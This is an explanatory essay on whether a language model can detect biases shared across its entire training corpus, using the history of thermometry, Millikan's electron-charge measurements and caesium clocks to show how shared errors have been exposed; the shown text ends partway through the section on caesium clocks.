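# Can a model detect systematic bias in a corpus that is its only source of evidence?

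## What is a corpus-wide bias, and why does more text not remove it?

A corpus is all the text a language model learns from. For a large model, it includes web pages, books, scientific papers and computer code. A corpus-wide bias is an error in the same direction across all or nearly all of the corpus's sources on some question. Suppose most reference books put the height of a mountain fifty metres too high because they all rely on one faulty survey. Someone who climbs the mountain with a good instrument can find the mistake, but a model that has only the books can't measure the mountain, and the books agree with each other.

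During pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every word that might come next. The training program then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the actual next word slightly more probable, and repeats this across the corpus. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes this process as estimating a distribution. If p is the distribution of text in the corpus and p̂ is the model's approximation to it, training minimises the average of −log p̂(x) over texts x drawn from p. The minimum is at p̂ = p whether or not the texts are true, so the model learns what is true only as far as the corpus reflects it. If seven in ten of the passages that complete a certain sentence complete it falsely, a perfectly trained model gives the false completions a combined probability of 0.7.

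Kalai and colleagues note that large models seldom make mistakes about facts that come up often, such as Einstein's birthday. They also show that a model can make mistakes even when its training text contains none. For example, if 20% of the birthdays in the text appear exactly once, we should expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after pretraining. More mentions of those birthdays would help. A corpus-wide bias is a different problem, because the model has correctly learned text that is wrong. Kalai and colleagues call this "garbage in, garbage out" and don't analyze it formally because they consider the statistics self-evident.

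### Random, systematic and shared error

The error of a report is the difference between what it states and the truth. Random error varies from report to report and shrinks when many reports are averaged. Systematic error, or bias, shifts reports in the same direction, so averaging does not remove it. Bell (1999) writes in *A Beginner's Guide to Uncertainty of Measurement* that with a systematic effect "you learn nothing extra just by repeating measurements", and that the person measuring may not be able to tell the effect is there. According to the standard international guide to measurement uncertainty (Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology [JCGM], 2008), an unrecognised systematic effect cannot be included in the stated uncertainty of a result, but it still adds to the error.

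A shared error is one that several sources make because they copy it or because a common cause affects them all. It can start as a random error. JCGM notes that a random component in one measurement may become a systematic component in another measurement that uses the first as an input. Suppose a surveyor measuring a mountain's height misreads a dial once, which is a random error. If a thousand atlases then print that figure, they all share the error, and the number of atlases adds no evidence about the mountain's height.

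All this fits into one line of algebra:

y = t + b + s + e

Here y is a report, t the truth, b the error that all the sources share, s the source's own error and e the noise in that particular report. Laboratories have used the same model for decades. ISO's *Accuracy (trueness and precision) of measurement methods and results* (2020), the international standard for estimating the bias of a measurement method, defines a result as the sum of a reference value, the bias of the method, the bias of the individual laboratory and random error. The laboratories correspond to the sources, and they share the bias of the method.

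Suppose 10,000 sources each independently report a quantity whose true value is 100. The shared error is 2, and the sources' own errors and the noise together scatter the reports with a standard deviation of 5. The standard error of the average, which measures how far random scatter is likely to move it, is 5/√10,000 = 0.05, so the average lands very close to 102. The usual 95% interval runs from about 101.9 to 102.1, and the true value is forty standard errors from its centre. A million reports would reduce the standard error to 0.005, but the average would still be about 2 too high.

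The average of the ten thousand reports is about as accurate as the average of six unbiased ones. Its expected squared error is 2² + 0.05², or 4.0025, compared with 25/6, or about 4.2, for the six.

Real surveys have done about as badly. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared three surveys with the official count of American adults who had received a first dose of a COVID-19 vaccine. Delphi-Facebook, which recruited Facebook users and collected about 250,000 responses a week, was 17 percentage points too high by May 2021. The Census Bureau's Household Pulse, with about 75,000 responses per wave, was 14 points too high. A panel of about 1,000 people run by Axios and Ipsos missed by 4.2 points in mid-May, and its much wider error intervals contained the official figure in 10 of 11 waves. In April, the Delphi-Facebook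 estimate was no more accurate than one from a random sample of fewer than ten people. Anyone who had only the two large surveys would have had two estimates that were both far too high, with tiny margins of error.

### Why the reports alone cannot settle it

If the truth is 100 and every source shares an error of 2, the 10,000 reports will scatter around 102 with a standard deviation of 5. They will scatter the same way if the truth is 102 and the sources share no error. The two accounts give every possible set of reports the same probability, so no set of reports can favour one over the other. More generally, a truth t with a shared error b gives the same predictions as a truth t + b with no shared error. Someone who starts out thinking the biased account half as likely as the unbiased one will still think so after reading every report.

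Statisticians call a quantity identifiable when the data and the stated assumptions leave only one possible value for it. Here the sum t + b is identifiable but t is not, a result that has formal proofs in more general settings. Separating t from b takes further information, often an anchor, meaning a value trusted on grounds outside the sources under test. The method in ISO's standard applies only if the laboratory can establish an accepted reference value to stand in for the true one. A chemist can do so by preparing a sample of known composition and seeing what the method returns.

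### Four forms of bias

The algebra above treats the shared error as a fixed number. A corpus can also have other forms of bias, and the form affects both how much damage the bias does and how likely a model is to detect it.

The simplest corpus-wide bias is a *constant offset*. If everyone in a village sets their clocks by a church clock that is five minutes fast, every reported time is off by five minutes, but the intervals between events are correct. *Big data, big problems* (2021), a reply to Bradley and colleagues, defends large surveys on this ground, arguing that a biased survey can still track trends if its bias stays constant or changes slowly. The argument is sound, but that condition did not hold for surveys of vaccine uptake. Bradley and colleagues found that the large surveys' errors grew from a few percentage points in January 2021 to double digits in May. The surveys were also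 unreliable for ranking states. Their rankings barely agreed with the official one in March, though the agreement was much better by May.

A stretched tape measure produces an *error that varies with the subject*. If the tape has stretched by 1%, it reads a one-metre shelf about a centimetre short and a five-metre room about five centimetres short. This is still systematic error under the JCGM's vocabulary of measurement, which defines it as a component that "remains constant or varies in a predictable manner". Errors in polls also vary with the subject. *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (Chooi, 2026) examined a survey of 60,000 Americans around the 2024 presidential election. Before weighting, the survey's typical error in a state's vote share was 13 percentage points for Donald Trump and 5 for Kamala Harris, so a single correction could not have suited both.

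A *repeated false belief*, such as the belief that lightning never strikes the same place twice, has no numerical size, so the counterpart of averaging is a majority vote. Adding more votes can make the result less accurate. If each source independently holds the false belief with probability 0.6, one source picked at random is right 40% of the time. The majority among eleven sources is right about 25% of the time, and the majority among ten thousand is practically never right.

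*TruthfulQA* (2021), a set of test questions built around popular misconceptions, raised the same concern about language models. It introduced the term "imitative falsehood" for a false answer that the model's training text makes likely, and argued that larger models should produce more of these because they fit their text better. This argument covers only fitting the text, and developers also refine a pretrained model in a later stage called post-training. According to Kalai and colleagues, post-training reduces some common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. But it often relies on human judgments of the model's answers, which are new evidence rather than more of the same text.

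A model may adopt a false belief that only a minority of its sources state. In its survey of earlier work, *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) reports that false continuations can become more probable than correct ones, particularly when the correct fact is rare or worded inconsistently. A false claim that is always worded the same way has an advantage over a true one that people phrase in many ways.

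A corpus can have *missing reports* even if every sentence in it is true. People breathe all day but hardly ever write about it, because everyone already knows it. *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* (2026) uses this example to explain what linguists call reporting bias, the gap between how often something appears in text and how often it happens. Unpublished studies leave a similar gap in the scientific literature. More text written under the same habits omits the same things. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (2026) presents evidence of this from models trained on images paired with text. More data or larger models did not appear to improve several kinds of reasoning that are basic for humans. This evidence is an extrapolation from observed trends, which the paper acknowledges could fail at much larger scales.

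Missing reports can also cause the other forms. In Chooi's poll the errors arose largely because Trump voters were less likely to be among the respondents. Chooi and Bradley and colleagues both use a formula from the statistician Xiao-Li Meng that shows how little of this it takes:

error = ρ × √((N − n)/n) × σ

N is the size of the population, n is the number of people who answer, σ is the standard deviation of answers across the population, and ρ is the correlation between whether a person answers and what their answer would be. The error is zero if ρ is zero or if everyone answers. In Chooi's data, ρ for Trump voters was about −0.0044, and even this small correlation made 4,222 respondents in Texas only about as informative as 19 people drawn at random.

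### What "only source" leaves open

A model whose only evidence is a large corpus still has many sources, some of them written independently of each other. The corpus also contains raw measurements, and dated predictions along with later records of what happened. Because the model can calculate, it can derive consequences from the reports that no single source states.

Calculation can sometimes reveal an error that all the measurements in a corpus share. Suppose a corpus gives the lengths of two boards as 101 cm each, and their length laid end to end as 201 cm. These numbers are inconsistent. If we assume that every measurement is off by the same constant amount, that amount is 101 + 101 − 201 = 1 cm, so the boards are really 100 cm long. This calculation needs no trusted ruler, but it depends on the assumption. If the error had instead come from a tape stretched by 1%, the measurements would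 have been about 99, 99 and 198 cm, which are all wrong but consistent with each other, so the calculation would not have revealed the error.

Dated predictions can also reveal bias, because they can be compared with what later happened. Chooi estimated the bias of the 2016 edition of the survey by comparing it with the 2016 election result, then used that estimate to correct the 2024 figures for Trump. The typical error fell from 13 points to 5. The correction used no information from the 2024 count, so a model whose corpus contained the earlier poll, the earlier result and the new poll could in principle have made the same correction. Chooi cautions that it worked because the bias was similar in both years and that it might not work next time.

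The election result served as an anchor here, but for a model it would be one more piece of text. An anchor can be in the corpus, as long as it is outside the sources being tested and there is some reason to think it doesn't share their error. That reason is seldom conclusive. For example, Bradley and colleagues judged the surveys against an official vaccine count that was itself compiled, with delays, from state reports, so they repeated their analysis assuming the count was off by 5% or 10%.

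A model can compare and calculate with what it has absorbed, but it may have no record of which document a claim came from, or of whether two documents copied a third. Its developers have the documents and may know the website and date of each one. They can also count duplicates, or leave some sources out and train a second model on the rest.

Knowing where reports came from can give reason to suspect a bias that the reports themselves do not show. The Delphi-Facebook survey sampled Facebook users and did not adjust for education, so people without a college degree were underrepresented by nearly 20 points even after weighting. These people were also less likely to be vaccinated, so anyone who knew how the survey worked had reason to suspect that its estimate of vaccination was too high. This could not be seen from the 250,000 weekly answers about vaccination alone.

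Developers can also collect new evidence. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* found promise in instructing people who describe images to include information they would normally leave out. That may well be the best remedy where it is affordable, but it changes the problem because the corpus is no longer the only source. Developers have also read many of the same books as everyone else, so they may already believe a biased sentence, in which case knowing which website it came from won't help them much.

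## How did scientists choose a thermometer without a true one to check it against?

Developers who share a corpus's mistaken belief have no better source to turn to. The makers of the first thermometers were in a similar position. They had liquids that expand when warmed and instruments that disagreed, but no thermometer known to be right. Scientists today have measured the error in their temperature scale at the boiling point of water, and it is only about a hundredth of a degree. The historian and philosopher Hasok Chang describes much of this history in *Inventing Temperature* (2004).

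Chang calls this the problem of nomic measurement, after the Greek word for law. NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, a set of lecture notes on Chang's book, breaks it into steps. We want to measure a quantity X, such as temperature, that we cannot observe directly, so we infer it from a quantity Y that we can observe, such as the height of a column of mercury. The inference needs a law linking the two, X = f(Y). To test that law we would have to compare values of Y with values of X, but we have no values of X until we have a thermometer we trust.

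Thermometers filled with different liquids make the problem visible. Suppose we mark each instrument at the freezing and boiling points of water, call these 0 and 100, and divide the space between them into a hundred equal parts. Side by side in the same bath, the thermometers then give these readings:

| Mercury | Alcohol | Water |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 | 22 | 5 |
| 50 | 44 | 26 |
| 75 | 70 | 57 |
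| 100 | 100 | 100 |

The mercury and alcohol thermometers agree at the two ends of the scale because we calibrated them to. Where they disagree in between, at most one can be right, and the readings are equally consistent with mercury expanding evenly and with alcohol expanding evenly. In the earlier example, we could not tell from the reports whether the true value was 100 with a shared error of 2 or 102 with no error. Here the unknown error is a curve, because it can vary with temperature.

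Several of the people who worked on the problem believed that temperature was a real property and that only one type of thermometer could measure it correctly. On that view, choosing a liquid by convention, or treating each liquid as defining its own kind of temperature, would not settle which one was right.

### Fixed points that moved

Before comparing liquids, thermometer makers needed two fixed points to mark the ends of the scale. In 1693 the astronomer Edmond Halley complained that workmen graduated thermometers by their own private standards, "without any agreement or reference to one another". *Inventing Temperature* lists many proposed fixed points, including melting butter, the first night frost, the temperature of the Paris Observatory's cellars and Isaac Newton's "blood heat".

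Scientists could begin checking whether such a point stays fixed without a thermometer, by using a thermoscope, a tube of fluid with no numbered scale that shows only whether one thing is hotter than another. People had reason to trust thermoscopes because they roughly matched what the hand feels, but a thermoscope can also show when the hand is wrong. If you hold one hand in hot water and the other in cold, then put both into lukewarm water, the water will feel cool to the first hand and warm to the second. The thermoscope shows a single temperature, and we trust it over our hands.

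The boiling point of water was hard to use as a fixed point for thermometers. In the 1770s, even the best thermometers differed by several degrees Fahrenheit in where it was marked, according to Granados Mateo (2026), in *How scientists made temperature measurable*. Differences in air pressure explained part of this, and a committee of the Royal Society recommended a standard pressure. But Jean-André De Luc, a natural philosopher from Geneva, reported that water became more than a degree hotter between the first bubbles and a full boil. He suspected that dissolved air was causing some of the bubbling, so he spent four weeks shaking a flask of water to remove it. At normal pressure, the airless water reached 112.2 °C before it boiled. In 1812, Joseph-Louis Gay-Lussac found that ordinary water boiled at about 101.2 °C in a glass vessel and 100.0 °C in a metal one.

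Henry Cavendish, a member of the committee, recommended putting the thermometer in the steam instead of the water. François Marcet confirmed in 1842 that this worked. When water boiled at over 105 °C, the steam above it was only a few tenths of a degree over 100. Around 1880, John Aitken found that dust-free steam could cool below its supposedly fixed temperature without condensing. In Chang's account, the steam point had seemed fixed because the air on earth is almost always dusty and nobody had thought to filter it. If every laboratory has dusty air, comparing their results will not reveal that the dust matters, so somebody had to remove it.

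### De Luc's mixtures

De Luc also tried to calculate true temperatures. He reasoned that if he mixed equal amounts of freezing and boiling water in an insulated vessel, the mixture's temperature had to be halfway between theirs. Other proportions would give other known values, and the best thermometer would be the one that came closest to them. He published his results in 1772, using a scale with 80 degrees between melting ice and boiling water. Where the calculation gave 40.0, the mercury thermometer read 38.6, olive oil 37.8, alcohol 33.7 and water 19.2. Mercury was the closest, and De Luc declared that nature had given us mercury for making thermometers.

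The calculation assumes that warming water by one degree takes the same amount of heat at any temperature, so that the specific heat of water is constant. If it instead rose steadily by 10% between 0 and 100 °C, an equal mixture would settle at about 51.2 °C, and a perfect thermometer would appear to read 1.2 degrees too high. Finding out whether the specific heat is constant takes a thermometer, which is what De Luc was trying to choose.

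The theories of the time could not settle the question. Many scientists thought heat was a fluid, called caloric, but they disagreed about how it behaved. In 1803 René-Just Haüy argued that mixtures of hot and cold water must be cooler than De Luc had calculated. In 1808 John Dalton argued that they must be hotter, because mixing reduces the water's capacity for caloric. In 1821 Pierre-Simon Laplace derived a proof that air expands in exact proportion to temperature, but it depended on assumptions about how particles of caloric repel each other, and nobody could observe this repulsion.

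Gay-Lussac and Dalton both reported in 1802 that all gases expand by the same fraction for the same rise in temperature. This agreement might suggest that only temperature governs their expansion, but Chang points out that gases could still expand unevenly if they all followed the same curve.

### Regnault's test

Henri Victor Regnault, a French experimentalist who published his results in 1847, asked for less. He did not try to show that a thermometer was right. He required only that "all thermometers of that type must at least agree with each other" under the same conditions, which he called comparability. Mercury thermometers failed this test. The readings below are in degrees Celsius, with the air thermometer for comparison:

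| Air thermometer | 150 | 200 | 250 | 300 | 350 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury in ordinary glass | 149.80 | 199.70 | 250.05 | 301.08 | 354.00 |
| Mercury in Swedish glass | 150.15 | 200.50 | 251.44 | – | – |
| Mercury in green glass | 150.30 | 200.80 | 251.85 | – | – |
| Mercury in Choisy-le-Roi crystal | 150.40 | 201.25 | 253.00 | 305.72 | 360.50 |

Both the glass and the mercury expand when heated, and each kind of glass expands differently. All four thermometers agreed at 0 and 100 degrees, but by 350 degrees two of them were 6.5 degrees apart.

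Air thermometers did much better. Regnault filled one with air at a pressure of 763 millimetres of mercury at the freezing point and another at 583 millimetres, and they stayed within 0.3 degrees of each other up to about 340 °C. *Standard Scale of Temperatures*, a chapter in an early textbook on measuring high temperatures, reports that his hydrogen and carbon dioxide thermometers agreed with air to about 0.2 degrees, the limit of his precision. But when the air thermometer read about 321 °C, the sulfur dioxide thermometer read nearly 3 degrees lower. Regnault chose air as his standard for temperatures above 100 °C.

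Regnault's air thermometer had a mercury thermometer inside it, which measured the temperature of the air in some thin connecting tubes. Regnault had just discredited mercury thermometers, but Chang thinks he was entitled to use one here. The tubes held little air and stayed at low temperatures, where mercury and air thermometers agree well, so any error would have had little effect on the result.

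Comparability relies on the assumption that a real physical property has no more than one definite value in a given situation. Chang calls this the principle of single value. If two thermometers in the same bath give different readings, at least one is wrong. Chang thinks neither logic nor experience can prove the principle, but that we cannot accept as real anything that violates it.

Regnault's test is also an example of overdetermination, which means determining one quantity in several ways so that disagreement exposes a false assumption. De Luc's test did this too, since he determined the temperature of each mixture once by calculation and once by thermometer. But when he got 40.0 and 38.6, the fault could have been in the thermometer, in the assumption about specific heat or in the assumption that no heat was lost. The physicist Pierre Duhem later argued that, in general, an experiment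 can only refute a group of hypotheses as a whole. Regnault's test needed hardly any assumptions about heat, so when a thermometer failed, little else could have been at fault. Chang calls this approach minimalist overdetermination.

A language model with Regnault's tables in its corpus could apply the same test and reject mercury thermometers at high temperatures without knowing any true temperatures. But it could do so only because Regnault had tried several kinds of glass. If every instrument maker had bought glass from the same factory, their thermometers would have agreed, and the tables would not have revealed the error.

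### Why agreement was not enough

A type of thermometer that fails the comparability test cannot be accurate, but one that passes may still be wrong. Chang also notes that the test might not settle the choice, because several types could pass and still disagree with each other, or none could pass. Granados Mateo adds that one can always think of something else to vary, so at some point Regnault had to judge that the agreement was good enough.

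Air thermometers did share an error. According to corrections that James Joule and William Thomson later worked out, an air thermometer reads about 0.4 degrees too low at 300 °C. Regnault's two air thermometers differed by only 0.2 degrees at about 280 °C.

Regnault could have missed such an error, as a rough calculation shows. It arises because air is not a perfect gas, and it is roughly proportional to the air's density. One of his thermometers held air about three quarters as dense as the air in the other. If the one with denser air read 0.4 degrees too low, the other would have read about 0.3 degrees too low, and he could not have reliably measured the 0.1 degree difference. To find the error, he needed a much greater range of densities or better instruments.

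Pierre Chappuis later used better instruments at the International Bureau of Weights and Measures near Paris. *Standard Scale of Temperatures* reports that he found systematic differences between thermometers filled with gases that had seemed interchangeable. Between 0 and 100 °C, nitrogen and hydrogen thermometers differed by about 0.01 degrees, and nitrogen and carbon dioxide thermometers differed by up to about 0.06 degrees.

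### A scale that depends on no substance

In 1848 William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, praised the air thermometer as a practical standard. But in *On an Absolute Thermometric Scale* he called its scale "an arbitrary series of numbered points of reference", because it depended on the properties of one particular substance.

Sadi Carnot had argued in 1824 that the work a perfect engine gets from a given amount of heat depends only on the temperatures of the bodies that supply and receive the heat. Thomson therefore proposed a scale on which a unit of heat passing through such an engine produces the same work for each degree it drops, whatever the starting temperature. The new scale matched the air thermometer at 0 and 100 but differed elsewhere. A reading of 20 on the air thermometer became about 22.2, and 200 became about 180.4.

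This definition relied on a mistaken view of heat. Carnot thought heat drove an engine as water drives a mill wheel, with none of it used up. Thomson agreed, writing that the conversion of heat into work was "probably impossible". In a footnote he added that nearly everyone who had written on the subject held this view, but that "Mr Joule of Manchester" disagreed and had made some remarkable discoveries about heat from friction. Joule was right, and Thomson had accepted this by 1851. Counting authors in 1848 would have led to the wrong answer, even though one dissenter had already published experimental evidence against it.

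Thomson's second definition, from 1854, allows for the conversion of heat into work:

T₁/T₂ = Q₁/Q₂

Q₁ is the heat a perfect engine takes in at temperature T₁, and Q₂ is the heat it gives out at temperature T₂. Nobody can build a perfect engine, but the definition can be connected to a gas thermometer. An ideal gas would indicate Thomson's temperature exactly if all the heat it absorbed while expanding at a constant temperature turned into work. Joule and Thomson tested how far real gases depart from this by forcing them through a narrow opening. An ideal gas would come out at the same temperature, but a real one generally cools slightly. From such measurements, they calculated that the air thermometer's error was about +0.04 degrees at 40 °C and −0.41 at 300 °C.

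### Correcting a thermometer with its own readings

There is something circular about this, because measuring how much a gas cools takes a thermometer. A later method that NYU's notes attribute to Hugh Callendar and Henri Le Chatelier shows how the circle can be harmless. They write the law for a real gas as

pv = (1 − φ)RT, with φ = 0.001173 × (p/p₀) × (T₀/T)³

Here p is the pressure, v the volume, R a constant, T the absolute temperature, p₀ standard pressure and T₀ the absolute temperature of melting ice. The quantity φ is the gas's departure from ideal behavior. To calculate φ we need T, which is what we are trying to find, so we can start by using the air thermometer's uncorrected reading in place of T. We use the resulting φ to correct the reading, then repeat the calculation with the corrected reading.

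The starting error soon becomes negligible. At 300 °C (about 573 K) and standard pressure, φ is about 0.00013. If the first reading is wrong by 0.4 degrees, the calculated φ is wrong by about 0.2%, which changes the corrected temperature by less than 0.0002 degrees. The method works because the correction is small and depends only weakly on temperature. If it depended more strongly on temperature, each round could make the error larger.

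If the formula for φ is wrong, repeating the calculation leads quickly and smoothly to the wrong temperature. According to NYU's notes, this is why shrinking corrections for one gas aren't enough, and thermometers filled with different gases must also converge on the same temperature.

Chang calls this kind of progress epistemic iteration, in which scientists use an imperfect standard to build a better one, then use the better one to correct the first. People had reason to trust the thermoscope because of what they could feel by hand, and they then used it to correct their judgments by touch. Granados Mateo calls the process both conservative and revisionary. A new standard should agree with the old one over much of its range but may contradict it.

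The freezing point of mercury is an example. On an expedition to Siberia between 1733 and 1743, Johann Gmelin recorded a temperature of −120 °F and wrote that thermometers, unlike the senses, could not be deceived. The reading was wrong because the mercury had frozen. Thomas Hutchins measured its freezing point as about −40° in 1781–82, but he used a mercury thermometer, and nobody knew whether mercury contracts evenly at such low temperatures. In 1837 Claude Pouillet checked the value without relying on mercury, using an air thermometer to test a thermocouple, a device that measures temperature from the electric current across a junction of two metals. The thermocouple gave −40.5 °C, and six alcohol thermometers agreed to within half a degree. None of these instruments had been proved right, but they depended on different physical effects.

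Much looser agreement can also be informative. In 1782 the potter Josiah Wedgwood began measuring the heat of kilns by how much pieces of clay shrank. His scale put the melting point of gold at 5,237 °F. Other methods gave values from 1,301 to 2,590 °F, according to figures collected in NYU's notes, and the modern value is about 1,948 °F. In Chang's view, each of the rival methods was as poorly justified as Wedgwood's, and their main strength was that they agreed with each other. They agreed only roughly, but their range included the true value, and Wedgwood's figure was far above it.

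### How far today's scale is off

The main practical standard today is the International Temperature Scale of 1990, or ITS-90. It assigns temperatures to fixed points, such as the freezing points of pure metals. Over much of the scale's range, scientists use platinum resistance thermometers to measure temperatures between those points. A thermometer calibrated to ITS-90 will have any error that the scale has, so comparing a thousand such thermometers with one another would not reveal it.

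Physicists look for these errors with primary thermometers, which measure temperature without referring to any fixed point. Gavioso, Steur and colleagues (2026), in *Dissemination of thermodynamic temperature by gas thermometry below 300 K*, describe several kinds. One uses the speed of sound w₀ in a very thin gas of single atoms, such as helium:

w₀² = (5/3) × kT/m

Here m is the mass of one atom and k is the Boltzmann constant, which relates temperature to energy. Since 2019, k has had an exact value by definition. A laboratory can therefore find the temperature from the resonant frequencies of a gas-filled cavity and the cavity's size, which it measures with microwaves. Other primary thermometers use the electrical properties of a gas or the random electrical noise in a resistor.

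Helium isn't an ideal gas either, so its density affects the result. Gavioso and colleagues explain that laboratories have dealt with this by measuring at several pressures and working out what the speed of sound would be at zero pressure. This extends Regnault's comparison of densities. He checked only whether the readings agreed, but the way they change with pressure shows how large the error is. For helium, physicists can now also calculate the correction from basic theory, so a measurement at one pressure is enough.

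The current estimates are in *Updated Estimates of the Differences between Thermodynamic Temperature T and the ITS-90*, from the International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM). The differences below are in millikelvins (mK), or thousandths of a degree, and a positive figure means the true temperature is higher than the ITS-90 value.

| Reference point | ITS-90 value (K) | Difference (mK) | Standard uncertainty (mK) |
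|---|---|---|---|
| Xenon | 161.405 | −7.34 | 0.27 |
| Water, triple point | 273.16 | −0.07 | 0.12 |
| Water, boiling point | 373.124 | +9.74 | 0.6 |
| Aluminium | 933.473 | +28.7 | 6.6 |
| Copper | 1357.77 | +52.1 | 20 |

At the boiling point of water, the error is about sixteen times its uncertainty, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. Detecting it takes great precision, because sound travels at about 1,137 metres per second in helium at that temperature, and an error of 9.74 mK changes this by only about 1.5 centimetres per second.

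Even thermometers calibrated to ITS-90 can fail Regnault's test at low temperatures. *Direct calibration of resistance thermometers between 10 K and 25 K* (Imbraguglio, Steur and Gavioso, 2026) reports that four such thermometers disagreed by more than their calibration uncertainties, particularly at 19 K. The ITS-90 temperature there had an uncertainty of about 1.5 mK, compared with 0.17 mK for the acoustic measurement.

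The evidence is weaker at high temperatures. BIPM's figures above 335 K have not changed since 2011, and Gaiser (2026), in *The redefinition of the kelvin*, calls the lack of data above 400 K "severe". At about 601 K, the official estimate depends entirely on one gas thermometry experiment. At the freezing point of gold, three laboratories using radiation thermometers measured the difference as +56, −29 and +14 mK, with uncertainties of 22, 49 and 80 mK.

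Even methods that look different may share an error. Gaiser notes that one set of radiation measurements took its reference temperature from gas thermometry at 730 K. An error in the gas measurement would carry over into the radiation measurements, so agreement between the two would be weaker evidence than it seems. *BIPM's Highlights of the WG-CTh since 2024*, from a working group on thermometry, describes a proposed rule that the data for any new scale should come from at least two fundamentally different primary methods.

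### Is the scale getting closer to the truth?

Philosophers disagree about what this progress amounts to. Isaac (2019), in *Epistemic loops and measurement realism*, calls one side coherentists. They hold that a measurement is justified by how well it fits with other measurements and theories. Chang wrote that scientific progress "cannot mean closer approach to the truth", because we have no access to true values apart from our own methods. He thinks later standards are better, but by criteria that belong to the practice of measurement itself. Bas van Fraassen makes a similar argument about whether a thermometer's fluid expands evenly. Before anyone has built a thermometer, he writes, "there is no thermometer to settle that question". Eran Tal reaches a related conclusion from atomic clocks, whose official average gives more weight to the clocks with the best record of agreement. He thinks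 the system's success primarily shows that the instruments behave regularly. A coherentist could say that BIPM's table likewise compares one human procedure with another.

Isaac accepts that scientists have no independent access to true values, but argues that successful measurement still reveals something real, a position he calls fixed point realism. On this view, the boiling point of water and the freezing point of oxygen are stable features of the world, and the distances between them on a scale would stay the same even if our theory of temperature changed completely. His reasons are that methods with different theoretical assumptions converge on the same values and that repeated measurements become more precise. Scientists can choose what to count as boiling but not how far apart their readings are, so no definition would make the readings converge if nature were not stable.

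Precision alone does not rule out a shared error. Regnault's air thermometers, for example, agreed closely but shared one. Convergence is better evidence, but Isaac points out a limit. Many methods of measuring the number of particles in a standard amount of a substance agree. They all assume that matter is made of particles, so Isaac does not count their agreement as the same kind of support for that assumption. Similarly, agreement among thermometers calibrated to ITS-90 cannot support the values that ITS-90 assigns to its fixed points. Primary thermometers can test those values because they don't assume them.

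The thermometer evidence seems to favour Isaac, because nothing in the definition of temperature guarantees that a resonating cavity and the electrical properties of helium will give the same number. A coherentist could reply that laboratories may keep adjusting their methods until they agree. Gavioso and colleagues describe an international blind comparison of different primary gas thermometers between 4 and 300 K, which should make such adjustment harder. BIPM's working group reports that the comparison is nearly complete.

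## How did errors shared by a whole field's measurements come to light?

Physicists found the errors in today's temperature scale by building thermometers that work on different principles. Researchers in other fields have found shared errors in early records of ocean temperature and in measurements of the electron's charge, the rate of atomic clocks and the kilogram.

### The charge of the electron

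In 1910 the American physicist Robert Millikan began publishing measurements of the electron's charge from single drops of oil. He timed a charged drop as it fell through air, then switched on an electric field and timed it as it rose. The drops' charges were always whole multiples of one amount, which he took to be the charge of a single electron. By 1913 he had reduced his stated uncertainty to 0.2%, and according to the American Physical Society nobody improved on the result for a decade.

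Millikan needed the viscosity of air, η, which measures how strongly air resists a moving object, to calculate the charge from the speeds. The calculated charge is proportional to η^(3/2), so a viscosity that is 0.4% too low makes the charge on every drop about 0.6% too low. The results from different drops are still consistent with each other, and timing more drops doesn't reduce the error.

Millikan (1910) wrote that only the measurement of air's viscosity limited the accuracy of his method. In *On the Elementary Electrical Charge and the Avogadro Constant*, his fuller report of 1913, he reasoned that the drops agreed so well that any sizeable error must lie in the constants of the formula. He had begun remeasuring those constants about three years earlier. He was right to suspect them, but the viscosity he adopted was still too low. The American Institute of Physics (AIP) calls this value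 "plausible but wrong" and blames it for most of the 0.5% error in his result.

The error came to light through X-rays. The atoms in a crystal lie in regular layers, which reflect X-rays at angles that depend on the wavelength and on the distance between layers. Someone who knows the wavelength can calculate that distance, then use the crystal's density to work out N, the number of atoms in a mole (a standard amount of a substance). Experiments with electric currents in solutions give F, the total charge of a mole of electrons, so the charge of one electron is

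e = F/N

The X-ray method does not involve air. At first, though, physicists worked out X-ray wavelengths from crystal spacings that they had calculated using Millikan's value for the electron's charge, so the method could not check that value. It became independent of his value in the 1920s, when they began measuring the wavelengths with ruled gratings, which are surfaces scored with fine lines a known distance apart.

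The values below are from SciPython's *Measurements of the electron charge over time*, in units of 10⁻¹⁹ coulombs. The modern value is 1.60218.

| Year | Physicist | Method | Charge | Stated uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1929 | Birge | Review of earlier results | 1.5911 | 0.0016 |
| 1929 | Bäcklin | X-rays | 1.5988 | 0.0048 |
| 1931 | Bearden | X-rays | 1.6031 | 0.0010 |
| 1935 | Bearden | X-rays | 1.6023 | 0.00017 |
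| 1936 | Kellström | New viscosity of air | 1.6071 | 0.0037 |

The value Raymond Birge recommended in 1929 was 0.7% too low, an error nearly seven times its stated uncertainty. Bäcklin's first X-ray value was too imprecise to contradict it, but Bearden's values were precise enough to do so. The X-ray results alone could not show which method was at fault. Kellström's new measurement of viscosity raised the oil-drop value by slightly more than was needed to match the X-ray results.

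### Caesium clocks

By definition, a second lasts 9,192,631,770 periods of the radiation that matches a particular jump between two energy levels in a caesium atom. The definition applies to an atom whose surroundings are at absolute zero. Most caesium clocks run slightly above room temperature, which makes it easier to control the cavity where microwaves act on the atoms. The electric field of the thermal radiation from the cavity's warm walls shifts the atoms' energy levels and slows the clock.

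Clocks at the same temperature slow down together. The slowing grows with the fourth power of the absolute temperature, so it is only about 4% larger at 303 kelvins than at 300. Two clocks at those temperatures would disagree by 0.7 parts in 10¹⁵, even though both were slow by about 17 parts in 10¹⁵. Comparing three such clocks in pairs can show how noisy each one is, but not how slow they all are.

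In *Shift of 2S1/2 Hyperfine Splittings Due to Blackbody Radiation* (1981), Itano, Lewis and Wineland calculated the error that thermal radiation causes in caesium clocks. Other physicists had already measured how a steady electric field changes caesium's frequency, and a standard law gives the strength of the field in thermal radiation. They combined the two and got a shift of −1.7 × 10⁻¹⁴ at 300 K, which slows a clock by about half a microsecond a year. They noted that this was large enough to matter in the best clocks.

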